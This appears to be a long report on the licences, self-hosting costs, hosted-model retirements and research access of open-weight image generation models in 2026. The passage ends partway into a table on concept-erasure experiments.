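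A furniture shop that uses its catalogue to train a LoRA for an Apache-licensed model can keep the file private, sell it or publish it. With Krea 2, the shop owns what it has added, but Krea keeps its rights in the base model, so other people can use the LoRA only on Krea's terms. To publish the LoRA, the shop must include the licence, state that it has modified the model and give the LoRA a name that begins with "Krea", such as "Krea 2 Oak".

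kruatech's *Krea 2 Turbo MLX*, a version converted for Apple computers, shows how these terms travel with a copy. Its name starts with "Krea", the licence is in the folder, and people must accept the terms before they can download the files. The person who made the conversion could not have removed the revenue ceiling.

The FLUX non-commercial licence covers both the original model and altered versions. The furniture shop could train a LoRA on klein 9B to see whether it worked, but it would need a paid licence before using the LoRA in its business. Some licences also restrict training on the pictures a model generates. Black Forest Labs forbids using them to train a competing model. In *License...?*, CyborgPaloma objected to a broader Tencent rule that barred people from using an earlier Tencent image model to improve any models except Tencent's own.

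Licences often restrict offering a model to other people more than using it alone. A public website running klein 9B seems to breach the model's licence even if it earns nothing, because the licence does not count use "in direct interactions with" end users as non-commercial. Krea's terms appear to let a start-up charge for access to Krea 2 if its revenue stays below the ceiling and its customers accept the licence.

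Krea and Black Forest Labs both require precautions against harmful pictures. Krea requires "reasonable and appropriate" filtering and lists free image classifiers, commercial moderation services and human review as possible methods. Black Forest Labs accepts either a filter or a review for unlawful and infringing content before anyone distributes the picture. An artist working alone could probably satisfy both by looking at each picture before publishing it.

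Under Krea's licence, failing to filter is a breach, and any breach automatically ends the permission it grants. An angry Hugging Face post about the filtering rule, *The model was killed by the license*, is right about that penalty. But the passage it quotes, which requires active classifiers and lets Krea "revoke access to the model family entirely" if a developer doesn't install them, isn't in the licence. The actual rule is more flexible.

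### Excluded countries

Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 licence (2025) does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. People there may be able to download the files but have no permission to use them, even for research or a hobby. MiniMax excludes the same places and the United States, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). The best-rated downloadable model of November 2026 therefore had no general licence for people in several of the largest markets.

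MiniMax has given H3-Image its own licence, separate from the one for H3, its video model. Much more is known about how the territorial rule works for H3, though the company's explanation of it is confusing. The H3 licence lists the EU, UK, South Korea and US as "Excluded Territories", according to the definition Shinku quotes in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. But the question in MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* is why the licence is "limited to" those four places, which is the reverse of the rule.

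People in those places can apply to use H3. 박 (2026) reports in *중 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* that MiniMax considers the applicant's purpose, means of distribution, safeguards and compliance with local rules. However, Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, quotes MiniMax's head of developer relations as writing that "apply will auto get access". Applicants may therefore have to do little more than fill in a form, though they also take on any promises it contains.

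Anyone can use H3 through MiniMax's paid API, 박 adds. A Korean studio can therefore pay for videos from MiniMax's servers at once, but must apply before running the free model weights on its own servers. This reverses the usual difference between the two forms of release. Atlas Cloud also found that the API terms include a limited promise to defend customers against patent and copyright claims, whereas people who use the weights must cover MiniMax's losses.

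### When permission can end

Krea can end its licence for any reason by giving thirty days' notice. The user must then stop using the model and destroy every copy, including any fine-tuned versions. The furniture shop would lose its LoRA even if it had followed every rule. Black Forest Labs can end the klein 9B licence at any time, without a notice period.

A user can also lose the licence by suing someone. The FLUX licence ends when a user claims that the model or its filters infringe the user's own rights. Krea's clause covers any legal claim against anyone that relates to the model or its outputs. Under a literal reading, a studio could lose its licence by suing a client who hadn't paid for a set of Krea pictures.

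The two licences are more lenient about existing pictures. Krea's clause on the ownership of pictures survives termination, as does Black Forest Labs' permission to use them commercially, but so does the clause that forbids commercial use of "data produced by" the FLUX model.

Qwen-Image-2512 is under Apache 2.0, which can't be revoked, so Alibaba's later change to a research licence doesn't affect it. Someone who gets a copy today has the same rights as a business that downloaded it in December 2025, even if the copy comes from someone other than Alibaba. If Alibaba deleted its download page, other people could keep sharing the files. A careful business would keep the licence file with the weights so it can later show which terms it relied on.

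Fine-tuned versions of Qwen-Image-2.1 are under its research licence, so a business needs an agreement to build a product on them, however small its revenue. A LoRA made for one network often doesn't work on another, so a company that stays with Qwen-Image-2512 may not benefit from LoRAs that hobbyists make for 2.1.

### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024 under a licence for non-commercial research. Small businesses needed a Creator License, which cost $20 a month and covered up to 6,000 images a month, and larger ones had to negotiate a licence. Under the termination clause, anyone whose licence ended had to delete the models they had made from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

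Within a week Civitai, the main website where hobbyists share image models, had temporarily banned everything based on Stable Diffusion 3, as well as LoRAs trained on pictures the model had generated. Civitai worried that Stability AI might gain power over every fine-tuned version, and over unrelated models with some Stable Diffusion 3 pictures in their training data. If a creator stopped paying, or a new owner of Stability AI changed its policy, a popular model and everything built on it might have to be removed.

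The licence also discouraged volunteers from fixing the model's problems with human figures. Volunteers had repaired many weaknesses in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning them, but few people wanted to do the same for a model whose owner might order them to delete the result.

Stability AI's new Community License of 5 July let businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue use the model for free and set no limit on the number of images. The company promised not to make people delete their images or fine-tuned models as long as they followed the licence and its usage policy. The licence still banned using the model or its outputs to create a rival foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. Civitai then lifted its own ban on the model.

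Krea's 2026 licence has the same revenue ceiling as Stability AI's July 2024 licence, but it lets Krea order users to destroy their fine-tuned versions. In that respect it is closer to the terms that Stability AI had to abandon. Kruatech and others have converted and shared Krea 2 despite this clause.

### A design studio in Germany and in India

The table shows whether a hypothetical design studio in Germany or India could run each of five downloadable models on its own computers and sell the pictures to clients. The studio has annual revenue of $800,000 and no paid licence or special permission from any developer.

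| Model | In Germany | In India |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Yes | Yes |
| Krea 2 Turbo | Yes, with content filtering | Yes, with content filtering |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | Not safely without a paid licence | Not safely without a paid licence |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | No | Yes, within Tencent's other terms |
| MiniMax H3-Image | No | Possibly, depending on the commercial terms |

Qwen-Image-2512 is the simplest choice in both countries. The studio's permission to use the model would not change if the studio doubled its revenue, was bought by a large advertising group or started selling access to the model.

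The studio can use Krea 2 Turbo for now, but another $200,000 of revenue would bring it to the licence's revenue limit. It would then have to stop using the model for business and buy a licence. Krea sells a standard licence for $1,000 a month per model, but it excludes client work, which is the studio's whole business, so the studio would have to negotiate an enterprise agreement. It might prefer to negotiate this before training its staff and a dozen LoRAs on Krea 2.

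The studio could argue that the clause on pictures in FLUX.2 klein 9B's licence allows paid work, but relying on that would not be safe. It could instead buy a commercial licence from Black Forest Labs, which has separate terms for EU customers, last updated in August 2026. Klein 4B would be free in either country.

In Germany, the studio has no licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 and would need special permission to use H3-Image's weights, so it would be easier to pay for H3-Image pictures through the API. Neither territorial exclusion applies in India, but Tencent's Hunyuan licences usually restrict where people may use the outputs as well as the model, so an Indian studio could have a problem serving a German client. Comfy sells a monthly licence for MiniMax models aimed at studios that do client work, which suggests that the free licence may not cover such work. The studio should check this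 before accepting an order.

If the terms do cover it, moving from Germany to India would give the studio access to a much better free model, even if its computers, staff and revenue stayed the same.

### Enforcement

Developers don't appear to have sued any users for breaking the licence on a downloadable image model, at least in any widely reported case. Most breaches would be hard to notice, because a program such as ComfyUI can run offline and the model's developer receives no record of the pictures. An advertisement doesn't usually reveal which model made it, and even someone who guessed correctly wouldn't know whether the studio had bought a licence.

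Companies that sell access to a model advertise it by name, and people who share altered versions do so on public websites, so both are much easier to find than a freelancer working at home. Restrictions on hosting and naming are therefore more practical to enforce than rules about what the freelancer does. In the Stable Diffusion 3 dispute, Civitai removed models from circulation without a court order because it was unsure what the licence meant.

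Access gates, such as the one the European Open Source AI Index records for FLUX.2 dev, work less well. The FLUX non-commercial licence lets people redistribute the weights for non-commercial purposes, and a user has uploaded klein 9B's files to a separate page with the licence attached. Black Forest Labs can then use the original gate to identify only the people who came through it. Territorial limits have also had mixed results. According to CBINEWS's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026), some users could no longer download the H3 video model normally, while Atlas Cloud says approval was nearly automatic for those who applied.

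No court seems to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, and training sets the weights automatically. A developer can reply that people chose the data, the network and the training method. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence may still bind people as a contract, which is why Krea's terms treat downloading or using the model as agreement. That contract would be harder to enforce against someone who got a copy from a third party and never saw the terms.

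A small business may be more likely to face questions about the licence from its own customers than from the model's developer. Large clients often require a supplier to guarantee that it has the rights to everything it delivers, and a buyer of the business may want to see its software licences. A studio that had used klein 9B for client work could have to explain the clause on outputs to a client's lawyer, even if Black Forest Labs never learned that it had run the model. Krea and Black Forest Labs also require users to cover the developer's losses from claims over their use of the model.

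## When is self-hosting cheaper, and what does a small business risk by renting?

Even if the licence lets a small business run a model on its own computers, renting will usually cost less. At November 2026 prices, a new top-end gaming card has to make about 750,000 images before it costs less than paying Black Forest Labs to run the same model. Self-hosting saves money mainly for firms that make hundreds of thousands of images and for people who already own a suitable card. Most small firms have better reasons than price to consider self-hosting: the provider can withdraw a hosted model at three months' notice, and a firm loses control of every picture it sends to one.

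### How much memory a model needs

A self-hoster first needs a graphics card with enough memory, or VRAM. The weights take up most of it, and their size is easy to work out:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 8 bits, FLUX 3 Image Klein's image network therefore needs 5.6 GB. The card also has to hold the network's intermediate results and the weights of the text encoder and decoder. Pinggy's *Best Open-Weight AI Image Models to Self-Host in 2026, Ranked* (2026) warns that the published size of Klein's weights excludes all of this, as well as the prompt-expansion tool that Black Forest Labs recommends.

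Programs can use less graphics card memory by loading the model's parts in turn. The text encoder runs only once for each prompt, so the program can then move it to the computer's ordinary memory and leave the card's memory free for the image network. This technique, called offloading, adds some time to every picture. Black Forest Labs says that the 8-bit build of Klein runs on Nvidia gaming cards with as little as 8 GB of memory.

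| Model | Weights of the image network | Realistic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 11.2 GB at 16 bits | A gaming card with 8 GB, using the 8-bit build |
| FLUX.2 dev | 64 GB at 16 bits | A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB, after quantisation |
| H3-Image | 68.65 GB as downloaded | A workstation card or a server |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 160 GB at 16 bits | At least three data-centre cards with 80 GB each |

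FLUX.2 dev's text encoder is a language model with 24 billion parameters, which adds 48 GB to the memory needed at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the encoder and the image network together need 28 GB. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of memory for its largest gaming card, so both would fit, with 4 GB left for everything else.

H3-Image was the best-rated downloadable model in November 2026, but it is far less convenient to run. The whole download is about 135 GB, of which the text encoder is 66.7 GB. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, could hold the text encoder or the rest of the model, but not both at once without quantisation. Wccftech (2026) put the card's price at $13,250, up more than 50%.

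HunyuanImage 3.0 uses only 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, but all 80 billion have to stay in memory. According to Pinggy, Tencent recommends eight 80 GB GPUs for the Instruct version. Few small businesses would buy such a machine to make pictures, so most would have to rent one.

### What a card costs in late 2026

Graphics cards became much more expensive during 2026. The table compares US launch prices with the lowest prices that hardware sites found later.

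| Card | Memory | Launch price | Around August 2026 | Late October to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,288 | $6,599 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,256 | $2,000 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $949 | – |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $629 | – |
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | $249 | – | $420 |

The August prices come from Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found the $6,599 card on 15 November, when the card was scarce enough for a restock to be news. A week earlier, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported that neither company had a desktop with the card ready to buy, and that Amazon listed one card at $7,679.80. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported that the second-best card now cost more than the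 best one had at launch.

TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries and found that prices rose 35% overall in three months. The RTX 5050 sold for 68% above its launch price in the United States but 41% above on average across the ten countries, so estimates based on American prices may overstate hardware costs elsewhere.

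The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres are buying in enormous quantities. The Next Web reported that Asus and Gigabyte, which had blamed the shortage for their first price rise of 2026, had raised their card prices again. One buyer ordered an RTX 5090 for $4,429 through Nvidia's marketplace, but Asus refused to supply it at that price. Nvidia cancelled the order, and the card went back on sale at $4,982.

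The rest of the computer adds to the cost of self-hosting. In February 2026, a commenter on Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) priced the other parts of an RTX 5090 machine at $1,512, including $350 for 32 GB of system memory. Those prices have probably risen since.

### The break-even sum

Buying hardware replaces a price per image with one large payment and a small running cost. The number of images at which the two cost the same is

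images = hardware cost / (API price − running cost per image)

If running it costs nothing, a $3,000 graphics card breaks even at 100,000 images against an API that charges $0.03 per image, and at 600,000 against one that charges $0.005.

Electricity adds very little to the cost of generating an image. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Image Klein takes about 4 seconds to generate a one-megapixel image on an RTX 5090, using the distilled model and the 8-bit build. The card can draw 575 watts. If the whole computer draws 800 watts while it works, each image uses about 0.0009 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $0.0002 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Even at twice that tariff, the electricity would cost less than a twentieth of a cent per image.

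The API price for the same model starts at $0.009 per image. At a saving of $0.0088 per image, a $6,599 card breaks even after about 750,000 images. At the card's launch price of $1,999, it would have taken about 227,000, so the price rise has more than tripled the break-even point. Including $1,512 for the rest of the computer raises the current figure to about 920,000.

The next table applies the same running cost to three cards. The $0.005 column uses the price Artificial Analysis listed for Z-Image Turbo and for Fal's fastest version of FLUX.2 dev, and the $0.030 column uses the price of FLUX.2 pro.

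| Card | Against $0.005 an image | Against $0.009 | Against $0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 at $420 | 88,000 | 48,000 | 14,000 |
| RTX 5080 at $2,000 | 417,000 | 227,000 | 67,000 |
| RTX 5090 at $6,599 | 1,375,000 | 750,000 | 221,000 |

The cheapest card breaks even soonest, because a faster card makes the same images in less time. Black Forest Labs gives no time for the RTX 5050, but if it took 30 seconds an image, it would need 400 hours to make 48,000 images. That would be fine for a shop that can run batches overnight, but the wait for each image would frustrate a designer reviewing drafts. The API takes a median of 4.54 seconds, including the queue, so a firm would need something close to an RTX 5090 to match its speed.

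Choosing the API price for the comparison is harder than choosing the card. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Meta's hosted Muse Image at $0.010 an image, with a higher rating than any downloadable model. If a firm cares only about general quality and cost, self-hosting therefore saves it at most about a cent an image. A firm that now pays $0.211 an image for GPT Image 2 at its high setting might recover the cost of an RTX 5080 after fewer than 10,000 images, but it would get worse pictures, and it could also cut its costs by switching to Muse Image without buying a card.

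Resale can change the result considerably, because the true hardware cost is the purchase price minus the resale price. If an RTX 5090 sells for half its purchase price, the break-even point against $0.009 per image falls to 375,000 images. Someone who bought one at launch could probably have sold it at a profit in November 2026. Someone who buys at $6,599 risks a loss, since the price could fall sharply when the memory shortage ends.

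Someone who already owns a gaming card with 8 GB or more of memory needs no new hardware, so self-hosting is cheaper from the first image, not counting setup time.

### Labour, idle time and rented servers

Staff time can easily cost a small firm more than the card. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spends two hours a month updating software and fixing workflows that updates break, the firm spends $100 a month on maintenance. At a saving of $0.0088 an image, it must make more than 11,000 images a month to cover that, before recovering any of the hardware cost.

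A furniture shop that publishes 100 pictures a month and generates 20 drafts for each would pay $18 a month for its 2,000 images at Klein's price of $0.009 each, or $60 at $0.030. Buying hardware makes no sense at that volume. Even an hour of staff time spent considering it would cost more than the month's images from Klein.

A company that sells printed T-shirts with automatically generated designs might need 300,000 images a month. The API would cost it $2,700. One RTX 5090 could do the work in 333 hours, less than half the month, for about $60 of electricity and the same $100 of labour. The company would save about $2,540 a month and recover the computer's full $8,111 cost in a little over three months. It would still need a plan for busy days, because one card makes at most about 900 images an hour, while an API can work on many requests at once.

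The furniture shop would use its RTX 5090 for only about two hours a month, wasting most of the card's value. A computer that idles at 100 watts all month also uses $14 of electricity, almost as much as the shop's whole API bill for the month.

Renting a server by the hour avoids the purchase and, if the firm switches it off between jobs, most of the idle time. Prices vary by card and provider, but at an assumed $1 an hour for a machine as fast as the RTX 5090, each image costs about $0.0011 if the server runs continuously. If it makes fewer than 111 images in the hour, the $0.009 API is cheaper. A server left on all month costs $720, the price of 80,000 API images. Rented servers therefore suit a shop that generates images in large batches, such as 5,000 product pictures in one afternoon, but not one that needs a single picture now and then.

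### When the licence costs more than the API

A business that doesn't qualify for free commercial use must also pay a licence fee. For the FLUX dev models, Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) lists a fee of $999 a month, which covers the first 100,000 images. Each further image costs $0.01.

Artificial Analysis lists FLUX.2 dev at $0.012 an image. This is probably a third-party host's price, because the price list in Black Forest Labs' *Overview* marks the model as "local only". At that price, renting costs as much as the licence fee alone at about 83,000 images a month. At 100,000 images, the licence saves $201 a month, which would take almost three years to cover the price of an RTX 5090. Above 100,000 images a month, the saving grows by only $0.002 for each extra image.

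The licence fee averages at least $0.00999 an image, a minimum it reaches at exactly 100,000 images a month. Even a firm that already owned the hardware and got free electricity would pay more per image than the $0.005 that Fal charges for its Flash version of FLUX.2 dev. If the same fee applied to FLUX 3 Image Klein, licensed self-hosting would also cost more than Black Forest Labs' own API at every volume.

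The $999 fee dates from September 2025 and may have changed. In November 2026 the company was offering the four plans described in Black Forest Labs' *Frontier models you can customize*:

- Builder covers 10,000 images a month for a firm's own operations and marketing, but not work for clients.
- Platform covers 100,000 images a month for companies that build image generation into a product.
- Professional covers 100,000 images a month for agencies. It includes three named clients and charges extra for each one after that.
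- Enterprise has negotiated terms and includes new models as they come out.

An agency with 20 small clients could therefore pay more than one with three large clients for the same number of pictures. An agency with many small clients should ask for a quote before buying a graphics card. Many small firms won't need these plans for FLUX 3 Image Klein, because its licence reportedly lets them use it commercially for free.

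A paid licence also leaves the customer dependent on the developer. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) promise no updates, maintenance or support for the dev models. Customers must report how many images they make, and the company may require them to install software that counts the images. They must delete a model, and any LoRA made for it, if Black Forest Labs tells them to or if their licence ends. A firm that wants to self-host to avoid losing its model would do better with one licensed under Apache 2.0.

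### Hosted models that close

A hosted model's price matters less if the model is about to disappear. OpenAI has closed or set a closing date for every image model it offered through its API before September 2026:

| Model | Notice | Closing date |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 1 Mini | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
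| GPT Image 2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A business that used DALL-E 3 and followed OpenAI's advice each time would have had to change models three times between May 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* suggested moving to GPT Image 1.5 or GPT Image 1 Mini, which it called the latest flagship models. Three weeks after DALL-E closed, OpenAI announced that both would close too. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT Image 2 as the replacement. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of GPT Image 2.6 on 4 November, and six days later GPT Image 2 also had a closing date.

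OpenAI has also shortened the notice it gives before retiring image models. In August 2026 it promised at least six months for generally available models, with no exception for image models. By November it had put image generation models in a group that gets at least three months, and it gave GPT Image 2 exactly three. The only dated version of that model is from 21 April 2026, so customers will have had it for less than ten months. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity, but they have to ask its sales team, so this is unlikely to help a small shop.

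Changing the model name in a program takes minutes, but checking the results takes longer. A shop with 400 product pictures in one style has to test whether the new model can reproduce that style, rewrite the prompts that no longer work, and perhaps remake the old pictures so they all match. If this takes 20 hours at $50 an hour, each change costs $1,000, the price of 111,000 images from Klein's API. A fair comparison with self-hosting should include this cost, which for the furniture shop would be several times what it spends on images in a year.

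When OpenAI retired the DALL-E tool in the ChatGPT app, Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* advised people to download their pictures before the deadline or risk losing them. OpenAI also closed the API for its video generator, Sora 2, in September 2026 and named no replacement.

### Google's Imagen

Google retired its Imagen models in 2026, but customers had trouble finding out when. An early version of Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* said they would close on 24 June, while emails that customers quoted on Google's developer forum said 30 June. On 15 June, Google set the date for Imagen 4 as 17 August, according to the copy of its change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026). The later date gave customers more time, but a firm that had rushed to finish by 24 June could have spent those eight weeks on other work.

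The suggested replacement also changed. The June guide pointed Imagen 4 Fast users to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but Google's later version recommends Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and lists features that customers would lose. The Gemini models return only one picture per request, while Imagen could return several. They produce only PNG files and always add SynthID, an invisible watermark that Imagen customers could configure.

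The change could also be expensive. Artificial Analysis listed Imagen 4 Fast at $0.020 an image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at $0.067. By the Elo formula, voters should prefer the newer model 80% of the time, but a shop that was happy with the old pictures would still have to pay more than three times as much. It could limit the increase by choosing the Lite version, at $0.034, or by using the lower "thinking" setting that Google recommends for former users of Imagen 4 Fast, if that reduces the price.

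The retirement of a hosted model doesn't always raise costs. Customers who moved from DALL-E 3 to GPT Image 1 Mini at its medium setting paid $0.011 an image instead of $0.040. They also got better pictures, as the newer model had a much higher rating, until it was retired too.

Two posts on Google's forum show how a business can lose a feature it depends on when a hosted model is retired. In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a customer said that some of its clients required models hosted in Canada. Imagen 4 seemed to be the only image generator Google offered there, so the firm thought it might have to remove image generation for those clients. *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026) concerns an app in which users marked the exact area of a picture to change. Google's suggested replacement didn't appear to accept such a mask. Another affected user complained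 that editing by written instruction was less accurate and planned to switch to FLUX Fill, which is available both as a download and as a hosted service.

Both cases come from a forum where people go when something has gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how many businesses had the same trouble. Many customers probably changed a few lines of code and carried on. The posts are better evidence that a replacement can satisfy the average customer and still be useless to one who needs it to work in a particular country or support a particular editing method.

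### Refusals, outages and confidential pictures

A hosted service may refuse a request that the customer considers harmless. Google's migration guide includes sample code for cases where a Gemini model returns no picture or a filter blocks the prompt or the result. A lingerie shop, a medical illustrator or a maker of horror games will see such refusals more often than a bakery. The provider can also tighten its filter without changing the model's name, so a prompt that worked last week may fail in the middle of an order. Self-hosters can choose their own filter, within the limits of the law and the model's licence.

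Outages affect both arrangements. When an API fails, its customers can only wait or switch to another supplier. A self-hoster whose only graphics card fails has to find a new one, and the RTX 5090 was hard to buy at any price. A small firm without a spare card may well lose more working days than a customer of a large API provider, whose engineers start repairs within minutes. The self-hoster could keep a pay-per-image API account as a backup, which costs nothing while unused.

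Confidentiality is the strongest reason for some firms to self-host. Suppose a furniture maker wants pictures of an unreleased chair. To use a hosted editing model, it must send the provider a photograph of the chair and a description of the scene. The provider may promise to delete the files and not to train on them, and most business customers can probably rely on that. But an agency working for the furniture maker may have signed an agreement not to show the design to anyone, which the provider's promise does not override. Some clients also require their data to stay in one country, as the Canadian case shows.

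If a firm runs the model on a computer in its office, a client's photograph never has to leave the building. The firm still has to check that every step runs locally, because ComfyUI can also call paid APIs, and an employee who chooses the wrong template could send the photograph out. Black Forest Labs requires usage reports from licensed self-hosters, but these are less worrying because the example in its terms is the number of images made, not the images themselves.

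### The risks of running it oneself

Self-hosters take on security work that an API provider would otherwise do. In June 2024 users discovered that LLMVISION, an add-on for ComfyUI, was stealing passwords and payment card details from their browsers. Volunteers write ComfyUI's add-ons, which have much the same access to the computer as any other program once installed. A firm that self-hosts to protect its clients' designs could therefore expose its bank account. It can reduce the danger by installing few add-ons and generating images on a separate computer that isn't used for email or banking.

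Sharing the machine creates another risk. Pinggy, which sells a service for reaching local programs from the internet, provides a one-line command that makes a copy of ComfyUI available at a public web address, which is useful for showing drafts to a client. ComfyUI has no password by default, so unless the firm adds one, anybody who learns the address can use the firm's graphics card and may be able to see its pictures.

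Technical support for self-hosted models mostly means searching forums. The developer of a free model has no obligation to help its users, and even the $999 licence comes "as-is with no technical support obligations". Hardware also ages. Nvidia no longer makes the RTX 40 series, for example, so a firm whose RTX 4070 breaks would have to buy a used one or a newer card. A self-hosted model doesn't improve after it is downloaded, while hosted rivals do. This is an advantage for a shop that wants its pictures to look the same for three years, but a disadvantage for an advertising agency that competes on image quality.

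### Open weights on someone else's computer

Small firms can avoid many of these problems by paying a third-party host to run an open-weight model. Competition can make this very cheap. Cloudflare charges $0.000287 for each 512 by 512 pixel tile of output from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 klein 4B. A 1024 by 1024 image has four tiles, so it costs about $0.0011. Black Forest Labs charges $0.014 for the same model, about twelve times as much.

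Prices this low weaken the case for buying hardware even at high volumes. If the T-shirt company used klein 4B on Cloudflare, its 300,000 images would cost $344 a month instead of $2,700. On the company's own RTX 5090, klein 4B would take about 1.2 seconds an image, so electricity would fall from $60 to about $16 a month. After paying for electricity and $100 of monthly labour, the company would save about $228 a month by running the model itself, and would need almost three years to recover the $8,111 cost of the computer. Klein 4B makes lower-quality images than FLUX 3 Image Klein, so the company would first have to decide whether its customers could tell the difference on a T-shirt.

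Hosts differ in features as well as price. Runware serves both versions of FLUX 3 Image Klein but accepts up to four reference images, while Black Forest Labs allows ten. Runware also sells the hosted FLUX 3 Image, at $0.048 for a 1K picture and $0.607 for a 4K one. Customers can switch models by changing one field in the request, so they could make drafts with the open model and pay for the expensive one only when a picture is nearly finished.

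A business that rents can sometimes keep a custom style. Black Forest Labs runs customers' fine-tuned versions of klein 9B at the same price as the ordinary model, $0.015 an image, though it says this may change after the public test. OpenAI, by contrast, has been closing self-service fine-tuning since May 2026, and will shut down any fine-tuned versions customers still have along with the models they came from.

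A third-party host can raise its prices, drop a model or go out of business, and the customer's pictures still pass through its servers. But a customer using klein 4B can switch hosts or self-host and keep the same model. Imagen 4 customers didn't have that option when Google closed it, because nobody else could offer the model. A business using FLUX.2 dev has fewer options than one using klein 4B, since it needs either a host that has an agreement with Black Forest Labs or a paid licence of its own.

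To be able to move, the firm needs its own copies of the weights and the licence, any LoRA it has trained, and the prompts, seeds and settings used for its important pictures. It should also try a second host before it needs one, because two companies may quantise the same model differently or add their own filters. At Cloudflare's price, generating 1,000 test images would cost a little over a dollar.

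## What can researchers no longer do with a hosted model?

Researchers with an ordinary API can measure what a model draws, but explaining the result, changing the model or comparing its pictures with its training data takes more access than most APIs provide. When Alibaba kept Qwen-Image-2.0 on its servers, for example, users could still count how often it drew a nurse as a woman, but they couldn't look for the part of the network responsible.

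Closures have hindered researchers less than this suggests, because much of this research never used the newest models. In 2026, many new papers still relied on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022.

### Five kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which lets a tester send requests and see the results, from white-box access to a system's weights and internal calculations. They treat training data, code and documents as a separate kind of access. Image research divides more finely:

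- Prompts and pictures only. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measured how often image models refuse requests for protected material. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused between 4% and 66%, depending on the material and the type of prompt. An ordinary API is enough for this, though it may not reveal whether a filter or the model itself caused a refusal.
- Seeds and settings. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) lists the picture size and scheduler for each model it tested. (A scheduler is the rule that sets how much noise to remove at each step.) Some APIs, such as Bria's, accept a seed, but customers usually can't choose the scheduler, so they couldn't reproduce this set-up.
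- Fine-tuning. A LoRA memorises more of its training pictures as its rank increases, according to earlier work that *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. The rank is the number of columns in the thin matrix B. To study this, a researcher has to train LoRAs of several ranks, and an ordinary image API doesn't allow any training.
- Activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its result, and gradients show how a small change to one number would alter that result. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, give Stable Diffusion pure noise and compare its predictions with and without a prompt. An API returns a finished picture instead of these predictions, so the method fails at its first measurement.
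- Training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, confirmed that Stable Diffusion had copied certain pictures by finding the originals in its training set. An API gives no access to that set, and neither do most downloads.

### Finding a concept inside the network

A single number inside an image network rarely represents something a person would recognise, such as a cat. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express these internal numbers, or activations, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They can then look at the pictures that activate an entry and try to name what it represents.

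In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied this method to FLUX.1. They found the dictionary entries easier to interpret than the network's neurons. They could also steer an image by adding an entry to the activations during generation, which is better evidence that the entry affects the image than a matching label would be.

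None of this would work through an ordinary API, which doesn't let researchers read the activations they need to train the autoencoder or add anything to them. Researchers can repeat the experiment on newer downloadable models, but outsiders can't check whether FLUX 3.1 Image represents concepts the same way FLUX.1 does.

### Removing a concept and testing whether it has gone

Developers may want to remove nudity, a living artist's style or a company's cartoon character from a model. They usually test the edited model by prompting it for the concept and counting how often the concept appears in the images. A model could pass this test because it no longer connects the word "cat" with cats, even if it could still draw cats under other conditions.

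Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested six removal methods on 13 concepts, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For cats, the procedure was:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "cat" and "dog", and check that the original model draws cats and the edited one doesn't.
2. Record the activations of both models for both prompts.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations, and use it to find entries whose response to cats became weaker after the edit.
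4. Add a few dozen of those entries to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, and use a detector to count the cats.

As a control, the researchers added the same number of randomly chosen entries. The table shows how often the detector found the concept again. Each range covers the removal methods they could test for that concept.

| Removed concept | With the selected entries | Highest rate with random entries |
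|---|---|---|
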